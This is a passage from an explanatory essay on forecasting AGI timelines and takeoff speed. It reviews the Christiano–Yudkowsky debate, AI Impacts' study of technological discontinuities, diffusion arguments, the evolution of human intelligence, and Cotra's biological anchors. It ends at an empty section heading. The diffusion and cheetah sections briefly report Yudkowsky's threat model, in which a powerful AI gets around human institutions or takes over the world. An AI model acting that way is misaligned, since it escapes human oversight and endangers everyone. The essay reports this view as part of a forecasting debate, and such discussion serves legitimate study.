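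Yudkowsky disputed the claim that valuable opportunities always attract investment. He drew on the investor Peter Thiel's idea that the world contains "secrets", important truths that people could discover but that few are looking for. If valuable opportunities always attracted investment, there couldn't be a large secret about AGI, and nobody could spend $1 billion on the key path to it unless someone else had already spent $100 million on it. He argued that companies would also have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19, because the profits from a fast vaccine in a pandemic were easy to foresee.

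Rob Bensinger asked whether the Wright brothers had known such a secret. He guessed that Christiano would say no, because many people could see that something like an airplane was possible, but few tried to build one because there was little money in the first one. Christiano answered that the brothers knew a little that others didn't, but that it usually takes many such discoveries to make something valuable.

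Holden Karnofsky, then co-leading Open Philanthropy, pointed to Thiel's own record. Thiel has made a lot of money as an investor, but Karnofsky didn't think any of his startups in physical technology had come close to their grand visions. Karnofsky couldn't see how a forecaster could give a sudden AI breakthrough more than a 5 percent chance because it might just be a fact about physics, without also giving 5 percent to every startup with an equally plausible story. This is a good reason to think that large secrets are rare, although a single one about AGI would be enough for Yudkowsky's argument.

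Evidence from AI is mixed on whether crowded fields improve in small steps. Christiano told colleagues on September 24 that he would soon be very surprised by a single clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on computing. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. Christiano looked at the original paper and found that the transformer had cut the computing needed for English–German translation by a factor of about 100, and for English–French by about 10. He counted both this and AlphaFold as evidence against his view.

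He defended his view by arguing that jumps shrink as a field grows. He thought the transformer was a smaller step than AlexNet, and he expected later steps to be smaller still. He predicted that by the time AI reached transformative tasks, no small group would beat its rivals by even a factor of two. Most of the analogies don't offer a prediction that can be tested this clearly.

It is less clear what counts as a crowded field. After any jump, someone can say that the winners were working in an uncrowded part of the field. In 1903, for example, few people were trying to build airplanes, but many were trying to improve travel. Christiano attributes the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, partly to a large laboratory entering a contest among lone programmers. That may well be true, but the claim that crowded fields improve smoothly is hard to refute unless forecasters define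 the field in advance.

AI has become crowded since 2021, but Yudkowsky's objection was that the money might go to the wrong part of the field. A trillion dollars could go into AI research while the decisive system came from a strange prototype outside the mainstream, much as the atomic pile came from a small part of all military research. He also thought that core research teams often gain little from growing beyond about 50 people, so a rich company couldn't overtake a small group with a better idea just by spending more.

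Christiano found it implausible that the key technology would be useless for everything else people do with AI. Those other uses should at least include automating AI research, which is an obvious place to invest. But his argument depends on spending rising gradually. He said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in one year.

### Nearly finished technologies

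Even if all three premises are true, Christiano's conclusion also requires an almost finished technology to have a substantial part of the finished one's effect. Yudkowsky thinks this is often false, and that people who expect small steps keep assuming that 95 percent of the technology will give at least 10 percent of the impact. He asked where the company was that had 95 percent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. A year before Bitcoin, there was also no cryptocurrency with all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The atomic pile did have a predecessor that could almost sustain a chain reaction, but it came only an hour earlier. He also said that a self-driving car that can handle 99 percent of road situations is almost worthless economically.

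Amazon and Bitcoin are weak examples because customers and traders gather where other people already are. A rival can be nearly as good and still end up with almost no market share, so a gap in market share doesn't show a gap in capability. The pile and AlphaFold 2 are better examples because they concern the capability of the technology itself.

Christiano answered that whatever a world-changing system does, earlier systems could do practically the same thing. He had no strong view about how many parts a predecessor shares with its successor. If an AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, he would expect that another AI, years earlier, could have done it in a month and would have got there first. Whether self-improvement works like this, or has a sharp threshold like a chain reaction, depends on facts about AI research that we can't learn from bridges and airplanes.

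### Counting past jumps

In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of AI researchers, tried to find out how often technologies improve in sudden jumps. Its researchers collected possible examples from their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, then looked for a measure related to each example that had enough historical data.

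The researchers measured each jump, or discontinuity, by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it covered at once. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was above 100 years. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new point fell outside any plausible continuation of it.

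A study of 38 trends in about 21 areas found 88 discontinuities, meaning sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 of the large ones were robust. Ten events produced those 14, because some events caused jumps in several related trends.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
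| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First nonstop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
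| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Several large jumps in technology had less effect than their size suggests. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains that the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but apparently never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. British warships had been growing roughly hyperbolically, and against that trend the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early.

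Nuclear weapons offer some support to both sides. Explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. But AI Impacts found no clear jump in destruction per dollar, although its cost data are weak. Christiano made roughly the same point to Yudkowsky. The bomb is also the best example on the list of a jump with enormous consequences, and those consequences didn't depend on the bomb being cheap.

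The first nonstop transatlantic flight, in 1919, shows how smooth progress can produce a sudden result. Airplanes had been getting faster for years, but this didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles without stopping. By then airplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Rockets later caused a similar jump once they had the range to cross the ocean, because a ballistic missile must be extremely fast to travel that far. Grace thinks an observer following rocket speeds could have predicted that jump. Someone who watched only the Atlantic record would have had no warning. If AI is like this, a forecaster can expect both steady progress in the underlying abilities and a sudden effect.

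Some famous inventions caused no robust jump. Penicillin didn't cause one in US syphilis deaths, which were already falling. Eli Whitney's cotton gin may have been 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but the data are too poor to be sure. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and results in the ImageNet contest that AlexNet won, had a jump of ten years or more, although the ImageNet trend before AlexNet was only two years long.

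### What base rate the study gives

The study gives several possible base rates. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one large and robust discontinuity. These discontinuities made up an average of 1.4 percent of new data points and accounted for 14 percent of all progress.

The 14 percent figure is probably the most relevant of these for a forecaster who wants to know whether AI will cross some threshold in a sudden jump, because a large jump is more likely than a small step to carry a technology past any given point. The 32 percent figure measures whether a trend ever jumps, and the 1.4 percent figure gives equal weight to large and small steps.

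All three figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. AI Impacts calls its own result a loose upper bound. A member of its team, commenting on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, explains that the 32 percent is the share of strong candidates that had a large and robust jump. Measuring how common jumps are would require a list of technologies that weren't selected for them. A commenter on *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* did something like this and got a base rate for big discontinuities well above 5 percent, with examples such as the Bessemer process for making steel. But that count includes jumps that are merely plausible, so it isn't a less biased version of the same statistic.

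The alignment researcher Rohin Shah suggested the 5 percent figure to Christiano and colleagues as a starting point. He supposed that one technology in twenty, the atomic bomb, had made a sudden leap in something people care about. In his view, a forecaster should move away from that figure on learning something specific, such as that a weapon relies on entirely new physics, and he saw nothing comparable about AI. Bensinger replied that knowing AGI would be a general intelligence already makes most of the comparison irrelevant, just as knowing you are in a bookshop makes it irrelevant that most shops don't sell books.

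Bensinger's analogy works if forecasters already know that AGI belongs with human intelligence rather than with other software, which is much of what the two sides dispute. Richard Ngo argued that the history of technology is still useful because it shows how rarely people make great leaps of insight and how often they exaggerate the difference between new technologies and old ones. These are facts about inventors and forecasters, so they may apply to AI even if minds have nothing in common with earlier technologies such as bridges.

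The choice of measures matters at least as much as the choice of technologies. AI Impacts separated features of products, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to a product's whole purpose, such as how much cotton a person can gin in a day. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large discontinuity. This supports Christiano's view that progress will be smooth in the things people try hardest to improve. But the sample is small, and if each of the six independently had the same chance of a large discontinuity as trends in the study overall (15 in 38), there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of them had one.

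Measuring jumps in years also hides some that would matter for AI. Suppose the computing power needed for a given result halves every year, somewhat faster than Christiano expected for most tasks. A ten-year discontinuity then requires a single idea that cuts the computing power needed by a factor of 1,024. The transformer's hundredfold gain in translation would count as less than seven years of progress, too small for the study to record. Yet a seven-year jump would invalidate most AI timelines. The study is therefore good evidence that century-sized leaps are uncommon, but much weaker evidence against smaller ones that could bring AGI forward from the 2030s to next year.

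### Slow diffusion and the electricity analogy

A working technology can also take a long time to have a large effect. The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as people and institutions adapt to it. Their use of "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet.

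Electricity is their main precedent. When factory owners replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor, they gained little, because the machines still took their power from the same central shaft. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. They also had to change how they organized and trained their workers. This took about 40 years from the opening of the first power stations.

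Narayanan and Kapoor expect something similar with AI because research is only the first stage. Companies then have to turn new methods into products, people have to learn to use the products, and organizations have to change how they work. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, safety requirements slow every stage. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by the number of users. About 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but most used it rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

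Evidence from 2026 suggests that electricity spread too slowly to be a good comparison for AI. As Scott Alexander noted, AI has mostly spread faster than the personal computer did. This makes sense because electricity needed new wires and motors in every building, while AI reaches people through computers they already own. But a company that buys access to a model in an afternoon can still spend years reorganizing its work, and fast growth in users doesn't show that this reorganization has sped up.

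Cotra gave a different reply in 2021, before the essay existed, when she told Christiano and colleagues that huge gains could come from industries with little regulation and no need to win over the public, such as chip design, software and logistics. Google was already using machine learning to manage the load on its AI chips. METR's finding that AI has sped up progress at Anthropic is what one would expect if she was right. AI companies can use their own products without waiting for hospitals or building inspectors, and AI research is the use of AI that affects timelines most.

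Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion. In his discussion with Christiano, he argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. He also argued that better AI won't build houses where building them is illegal. He therefore expects weaker systems to have little visible effect on the economy until one is powerful enough to get around institutions altogether. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that last step because they think people can limit how much power AI systems acquire, however capable the systems become. But if Yudkowsky is right about that step, slow adoption means people won't get the warning that gradual economic change would have given.

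For most forecasts, slow diffusion affects the date of transformative AI far more than the date of AGI. Suppose that AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2030. If it then spread as slowly as electricity did, its full economic effect would arrive around 2070. Alexander's estimate of the lag implies a 50 percent chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs before 2040.

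## Comparing AI with the evolution of human intelligence

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) asked people who expect a fast takeoff for the historical examples that best support their view. Yudkowsky answered in September 2021 with several technologies, but he listed humans and chimpanzees first and returned to them later. Human evolution is the only known case of general intelligence appearing, so it may be a better guide to AGI than ships and bridges are, although it is a sample of one.

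### The chimpanzee argument

Humans and chimpanzees share a common ancestor that lived roughly six million years ago, which is recent in evolutionary terms. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's but has the same basic parts. Yet only humans have landed on the Moon. Yudkowsky roughly estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology that humans have, but less than 10 percent of the effect on their environment.

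Yudkowsky argues that natural selection can't have added very many genes in the time human intelligence took to evolve, yet those few changes made humans capable in many fields at once. Early humans gained nothing from a talent for metallurgy or nuclear physics, but brains that had evolved to chip handaxes and outwit other humans turned out to be capable of both. He concludes that some small changes to a mind's design make it far more general. If AI researchers come across such a change, earlier systems that lacked only that change may have had little impact, and so given little warning.

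The existence of humans makes it hard to deny that such changes are possible. But a sudden takeoff also requires researchers to find such a change before less general AI has transformed the economy. Yudkowsky doesn't think the human case proves that they will. He accepts that AI may take a different route, because current training methods produce systems with wide but shallow abilities, unlike those of any animal.

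### What natural selection favored

Christiano had already replied to this argument in his essay. He argued that chimpanzees are useless at science because natural selection never favored it. Selection didn't favor building up a culture either. A group gains enormously when its members pass on what they know, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at both, but nothing pushed their evolution toward those changes. Once conditions changed and selection began to favor these abilities, they could improve very quickly.

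AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so they should pick up simple improvements early. Christiano expects smooth progress in whatever people are optimizing, and sudden changes mostly elsewhere. The AI Impacts trends in how well products did their main job fit this pattern.

He added that the probability of his story limits how much we can learn from the human case. Suppose a forecaster thinks there was a 30 percent chance that selection for intelligence would begin late and cause a sudden jump, even if intelligence has no special threshold. A threshold would then make the jump at most 3.3 times as likely (1/0.3). By Bayes' rule, a forecaster who initially gave a threshold a 20 percent chance can raise that to at most 45 percent.

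Yudkowsky objected that theories which explain away the few awkward cases usually deserve low priors. If the forecaster gives Christiano's story only a 5 percent prior, the evidence can multiply the odds by up to 20, and the same 20 percent could rise as high as 83 percent. The two men disagree mostly about this prior, which can't be determined from the fossil record.

His main objection was that Christiano assumes a smooth curve without deriving it. A difference between natural selection and AI development shows that AI progress might follow a different curve, but it doesn't show that the curve is smooth. A proper reply would work out how ability rises with brain size and better algorithms, and how impact rises with ability, then recombine these relationships for AI.

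Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable during human evolution. The human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let it do the same thinking with 19 percent. If more thinking were of little benefit, or more neurons added little thinking, selection would favor a smaller brain to save energy. Human brains grew instead. Economists call this kind of effect the Jevons paradox. For example, more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. Yudkowsky admits that very little about quantities can be inferred from the argument. So although he is right that Christiano assumes smoothness, he has no alternative curve for AI.

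Richard Ngo argued in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (Ngo, 2020) that Christiano's reply depends on two claims. He gave a 50 percent chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and a 30 percent chance that AI developers will continually pursue all simple but powerful improvements. A commenter pointed out that Christiano's reply would then have only about a 15 percent chance of working. Ngo had nevertheless moved only slightly toward expecting a fast takeoff, because he trusts an argument less the more detailed it gets.

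Ngo doubts developers partly because their field neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in the book *Perceptrons*. Developers may also optimize for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that other skills follow, as they did with GPT-3. That would repeat what made human evolution proceed in jumps. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that developers don't have to search well, as long as they keep judging systems by their usefulness. Current practice supports both views a little. Companies train language models largely to predict text, which isn't the same as being useful, but they choose which models to develop further by how useful they are.

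### Brain size or better algorithms

On September 21, 2021, Cotra asked Yudkowsky how much his view depended on the idea that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in something other than brain size. He said that if the difference were mostly size, intelligence would be less frightening and his views on takeoff would change.

Yudkowsky used large animals as evidence against brain size as the explanation for human intelligence. Elephant brains weigh three to four times as much as human ones. Dinosaurs had big bodies, so extra brain tissue would have been a relatively small burden. If adding neurons reliably produced intelligence, these animals should have become intelligent long before primates, who also had to get large heads through the birth canal. Yudkowsky concluded that hominids had better algorithms, which made each extra neuron more useful.

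Christiano thought that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the number of neurons, especially in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He said elephants need big brains to run big bodies and probably have far fewer synapses than humans. Birds are a problem for Yudkowsky's argument because they are highly intelligent for animals whose brains are small and use little energy. This shows that evolution often fails to produce a better brain even when an animal could support one. In Christiano's view, elephants would probably have become highly intelligent within about 100 million years and dinosaurs within several hundred million, but primates did so first, narrowly ahead of birds.

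Both men also cited the accelerating growth of brains in birds and primates. Yudkowsky said this is to be expected if good algorithms make larger brains more useful. Christiano agreed, but inferred that the good algorithms were in place well before humans. Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for important new algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, not specifically between chimpanzees and humans.

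Yudkowsky accepted that his model doesn't require a major innovation in that last stretch. He thought the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees should already have had 95 percent of what set hominids apart from dinosaurs, though he still expected many later changes to brain circuitry. Christiano accepted that what he called size might include the small algorithmic changes that usually come with it. He could also accept one innovation as important as the transformer after brains reached a third of their present size, if about ten similar ones had come earlier. Their views were closer than they had sounded, and neither was sure what they still disagreed about.

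### What neuron counts show

Neuroscientists have since counted neurons in several of these animals, or had already done so.

| Animal | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| Gorilla | 33 billion | about 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | about 8 billion |
| African elephant | 251 billion | 5.6 billion |

The whole-brain figures come from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015), which puts 97 percent of the elephant's neurons in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. *The elephant brain in numbers* (2014) confirms that an elephant's cortex has fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's is thought to have. Elephants are therefore not a counterexample to the view that cortical neurons explain intelligence. Yudkowsky can still ask why elephants never evolved more cortical neurons, since they could have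 supported them.

*Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) reports that the long-finned pilot whale has about twice as many neurons as a human in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex in mammals. If that is right, the number of cortical neurons can't be what makes humans unusual. But *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) describes an earlier prediction by its own researchers, based on related hoofed mammals, that the pilot whale has only about 3 billion cortical neurons, compared with 37 billion in the higher estimate. One team counts cells in sampled slices of tissue, while the other breaks the tissue down into a liquid and counts nuclei in samples of it. Because the two figures differ about twelvefold, the whale data can't yet show whether humans are unusual in their number of cortical neurons.

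Yudkowsky also claimed that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014) gives figures that roughly agree: the prefrontal cortex is nearly 30 percent of the neocortex in humans and 17 percent in chimpanzees. If the whole neocortex tripled, the prefrontal part grew by a factor of about 5.3 and the rest by about 2.5. But the prefrontal share is only about 10 percent in small primates, so it seems to rise with brain size across primates. The size of the human neocortex also fits the usual pattern for primates. Both facts suggest that human brains continued a primate trend, as Christiano thought.

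The counts support Christiano's view overall, but the human case still isn't reassuring. Humans have only about twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. If that explains the difference in intelligence, a doubling was enough to have an enormous effect. It would be easier to expect smooth progress if most of the difference came from something outside the individual brain.

### Culture as the source of the jump

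Culture is the obvious candidate for explaining why humans can do so much more than chimpanzees. Psychologists who compared chimpanzees with small children found them similar at tasks involving memory and physical objects, but the chimpanzees were far worse at learning from others. Humans who grow up without other people fall far short of normal human ability. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky himself warned against crediting the moon landing entirely to individual brains, since humans are also more numerous than chimpanzees and can pass on knowledge through language.

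Small improvements in learning from others can make a skill last much longer. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for 1/(1 − p) generations on average, which is 10 generations at 90 percent, 20 at 95 percent, and 100 at 99 percent. Ngo uses the increase from 90 to 95 percent to argue that culture may become useful quite abruptly once a species copies well enough. A commenter replied that some skills are easier to copy than others, so the number of skills a species can keep might still grow gradually.

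Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture. He gave 40 percent to the idea that culture isn't much use until a species has near-human abilities of other kinds, 45 percent to selection not having directly favored it, and 15 percent to its being too complex for them to acquire. Only the second explanation supports Christiano's argument. Under the other two, culture would have come suddenly even if selection had always favored it, and AI might likewise gain some important skill all at once when its other skills are in place.

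Even if culture did cause a jump, AI may be unable to repeat it. *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) describes the difference between chimpanzees and modern humans as a step from zero to one, which can happen only once. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that the human jump had causes specific to evolution. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Language models learn from humanity's written record from the start of their training, so they don't need thousands of years to build up knowledge.

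This is a good reason to think AI won't have the same jump, but other jumps are still possible. Human power also grew sharply after farming began about 10,000 years ago, apparently without any new kind of brain. AI might go through a comparable change if systems began to retain what they learned during use and share it with every copy, which current models do only to a limited extent.

### The cheetah example

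In his discussion with Christiano on November 4, Yudkowsky imagined that brains produce a substance called G, which stands for general intelligence. A little G doesn't help a species move much faster, but a great deal of it lets the species build cars. For nearly all of human history, the fastest animals were cheetahs and falcons. Yudkowsky then imagined an investor who owns the cheetahs and, unlike natural selection, can copy good ideas from any species. This investor would study falcons and put money into muscles and tendons. He would have no reason to copy humans until they were close to building cars, and by then they would nearly have taken over the planet.

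The example is an objection to Christiano's premise that AI will be valuable, and therefore attract many competitors, well before it is transformative. If general AI performs poorly as a factory robot for most of its development, companies may invest in better specialized robots and neglect general AI. In the closest parallel to human history, AGI would become able to build profitable robots an hour before it became able to take over the world. Yudkowsky said this scenario wasn't his median estimate.

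Christiano replied that the example is about being a better robot, while the important question is when AI can replace the people who design robots. The cheetah story has no equivalent, because natural selection did the designing and had no way to transfer that work to humans. Humans are good at breeding animals, so a small amount of G could have helped the investor breed faster cheetahs long before it produced a car. Christiano therefore expected mediocre AGI to be extremely valuable for research, especially AI research, years before the most powerful systems. To Yudkowsky, AI that could replace humans at designing better robots sounded like a sign that the world was about to end or already had.

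He also pointed out that evolution had a single winner with no close competitors. Christiano agreed that this looks more like Yudkowsky's picture of AI than his own. But companies, unlike species, can raise money, hire one another's researchers and copy a rival's design. Humans were perhaps tens of millions of years ahead of the next species, an ordinary lead by the standards of evolution.

Christiano and Yudkowsky even disagreed about whether intelligence helped animals only a little. Christiano thought that a human brain in an elephant's body would, after some practice, beat a real elephant without tools, because human brains are so good at controlling movement. Yudkowsky found this strange and wondered whether Christiano's whole view depended on it. Christiano said that an expert on animals might change his mind.

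Christiano seems right about which task to watch. As he would expect, AI is speeding up research at Anthropic before it can replace the researchers. Investors have also put enormous sums into general-purpose models, so they haven't made the cheetah owner's mistake in its simplest form. Yudkowsky could still reply that today's language models are the cheetahs.

### Scaling and warning time

If the human brain is mostly a larger primate brain, more computing power and routine improvements may be enough to take current AI systems to human level. A forecaster can then extrapolate from computing trends and estimate how much computation evolution needed. If the last step to human intelligence took a new algorithm, scaling could stall for years until someone finds the equivalent. In 2013 Yudkowsky called it "entirely pointless" to predict AI from computing power alone, because better algorithms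 keep changing what the same hardware can do. He told Christiano in 2021 that if GPT-style systems stopped improving without a new architecture, this would favor his own view of human evolution.

Ngo points out that if computing power and insights multiply each other's effects, an insight causes a bigger jump if it comes late, when far more computing power is available. Yudkowsky suggested in 2013 that adding hardware alone might take an AI design past the threshold for self-improvement, much as adding uranium bricks makes a nuclear pile critical. Success at scaling is therefore good evidence that AGI could come soon, but weaker evidence that it will come gradually.

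AI could go from chimpanzee level to human level quickly even if scaling is smooth. If the difference corresponds to a model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, training the human-level model takes nine times the computing power. If the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, that increase takes log(9) / log(4), or about 1.6 years. Christiano would say that people get more warning, because developers would already have made a chimpanzee-level AI far more useful than a chimpanzee.

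Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about how much warning an observer of human evolution would have had. Yudkowsky argued that someone who expected smooth change would have dismissed the importance of brains five million years ago, and again one million years ago. Even 20,000 years ago, this observer might have pointed out that humans could eat only what their surroundings provided and that their handaxes were crude compared with a liver or a wasp's sting. Christiano answered that brains had been growing unusually fast for millions of years and culture had been taking off for hundreds of thousands. He thought it should have been clear by 20,000 years ago that something enormous was only tens of thousands of years away.

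Christiano made his claim in hindsight, as Yudkowsky complained, and it is easy to pick out the right trend once the outcome is known. But the two also imagined observers who watched different indicators. Brains and tools changed long before humans had much effect on the rest of the planet, so an observer who waited for large effects would have had the least warning.

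## Estimating dates from the computing power of the brain

Forecasters who expect AI to reach human level through scaling use the human brain to judge how much scaling is enough. They estimate how much computation the brain does, or how much went into producing it, and then work out when AI developers will be able to afford that much. The best-known such forecast, Cotra's 2020 report, gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050. With newer data, similar calculations give dates around 2030, mainly because of an input that Cotra had spent little time on.

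### Computers as fast as a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, the part of the brain whose computations scientists understood best. He estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to do the same work and scaled this up to the whole brain, which gave 10 trillion. If computing kept getting cheaper at its usual rate, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

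Those two dates imply that the price of computing falls by a factor of 10,000 in 20 years, or by half every 18 months. At that rate, underestimating the brain's power tenfold makes the predicted date only five years too early. Much of the method's appeal is that even rough estimates of the brain's power give a fairly narrow range of dates.

Moravec was right about the hardware. Supercomputers reached 10 teraops before 2010, and graphics cards for home computers did so in the 2010s, but human-level AI didn't arrive with either. Moravec wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which means about 2028, though critics sometimes treat 2010 as his date for human-level AI. Shane Legg gives even odds of minimal AGI by 2028.

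The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar forecast in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. The result, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is 2,000 times Moravec's figure. Yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by about 2020, ten years earlier than Moravec's date, because he assumed that computing power per dollar would double every year. He expected human-level AI by 2029.

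Both men estimated the computation needed to run a humanlike mind. But modern AI systems also need training, and training a large model takes far more computation than running it for a day or a year. A forecast for such systems therefore needs a threshold for the amount of computation used in training.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model using the algorithms of 2020. She measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. She based her estimate on six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a probability.

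Three of the anchors assume a neural network about as powerful as a brain. Cotra put the brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP per second and added a factor of ten, because she judged the AI designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient. Existing networks do a fairly stable amount of computation per parameter (the adjustable numbers that training sets), so she could estimate that such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. That is slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The number of training examples a model needs also grows with its size, and here it comes to around 10^13. Her formula is:

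training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the amount of thinking a human does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, with α around 0.8. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run before it gets useful feedback. The central values give 10^16 × 10^13 × H, or 10^29 × H. Her full distributions give results about ten times higher, so a horizon of nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, means about 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

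The horizon length was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns to predict the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that must learn to master new skills over months may need examples that last for months. Most training runs would mix the two. In one of her calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest skills, the same share of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering that share from 80 to 20 percent raises the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training takes about 150,000 times as much computation. She therefore used short, medium and long horizons as separate anchors.

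The other three anchors start elsewhere:

- The lifetime anchor counts the computation a brain does while growing up. At 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years), this is 10^24 FLOP. Cotra multiplied it by 1,000, partly because AI systems need so much more experience than people do. GPT-3 had read about 100 human lifetimes' worth of text.
- The genome anchor assumes that the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but must learn over horizons of years.
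- The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was like a tiny worm doing 10,000 FLOP per second, with 10^21 such animals alive at any time. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^41 FLOP.

| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | 10^31 | 20% |
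| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about 1 year) | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure in the table is ten times the 10^27 that the multiplication gives, because Cotra also gave amounts of computation below 10^23 FLOP no probability and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10^27. The most expensive published training run at the time was for AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing the video game StarCraft, which used about 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if an amount companies could already afford were enough, someone would already have trained a transformative model.

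This step comes before Cotra extrapolates any trend, and it depends on the same view of technology that Christiano defended against Yudkowsky when they debated takeoff. If the lifetime anchor were right, companies could probably have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and the world economy could have gone from growing 3 percent a year to growing 30 percent with nothing in between. Cotra thought it unlikely that investors had missed such an opportunity. Someone who believes that large secrets exist would give the lifetime anchor more than 5 percent weight and get earlier dates.

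### From a threshold to a date

Cotra needed three more forecasts to turn the required computation into dates. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, and that cost to double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. All three trends eventually level off in her model.

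For each year, the model compares the computation a developer could afford with the distribution of what training might require. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports that this gave a 10 percent chance that a transformative model would be affordable by 2031, 50 percent by 2052, and almost 80 percent by 2100.

Developers who can afford enough computing power might still lack the right data or need years for testing, so Cotra thought her model was too optimistic about the near future. She thought it was too pessimistic about the distant future, because people would probably have found a cheaper method by then. She judged that the two errors roughly canceled out and rounded the median to 2050. The earliest and latest medians she found plausible were 2040 and 2080.

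*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra spent most of her time estimating the required computation and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms. Her focus seems understandable, since her distribution for the required computation covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). But prices, spending and algorithms determine the growth rate, and an error in that rate compounds every year.

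### Whether evolution's budget matters

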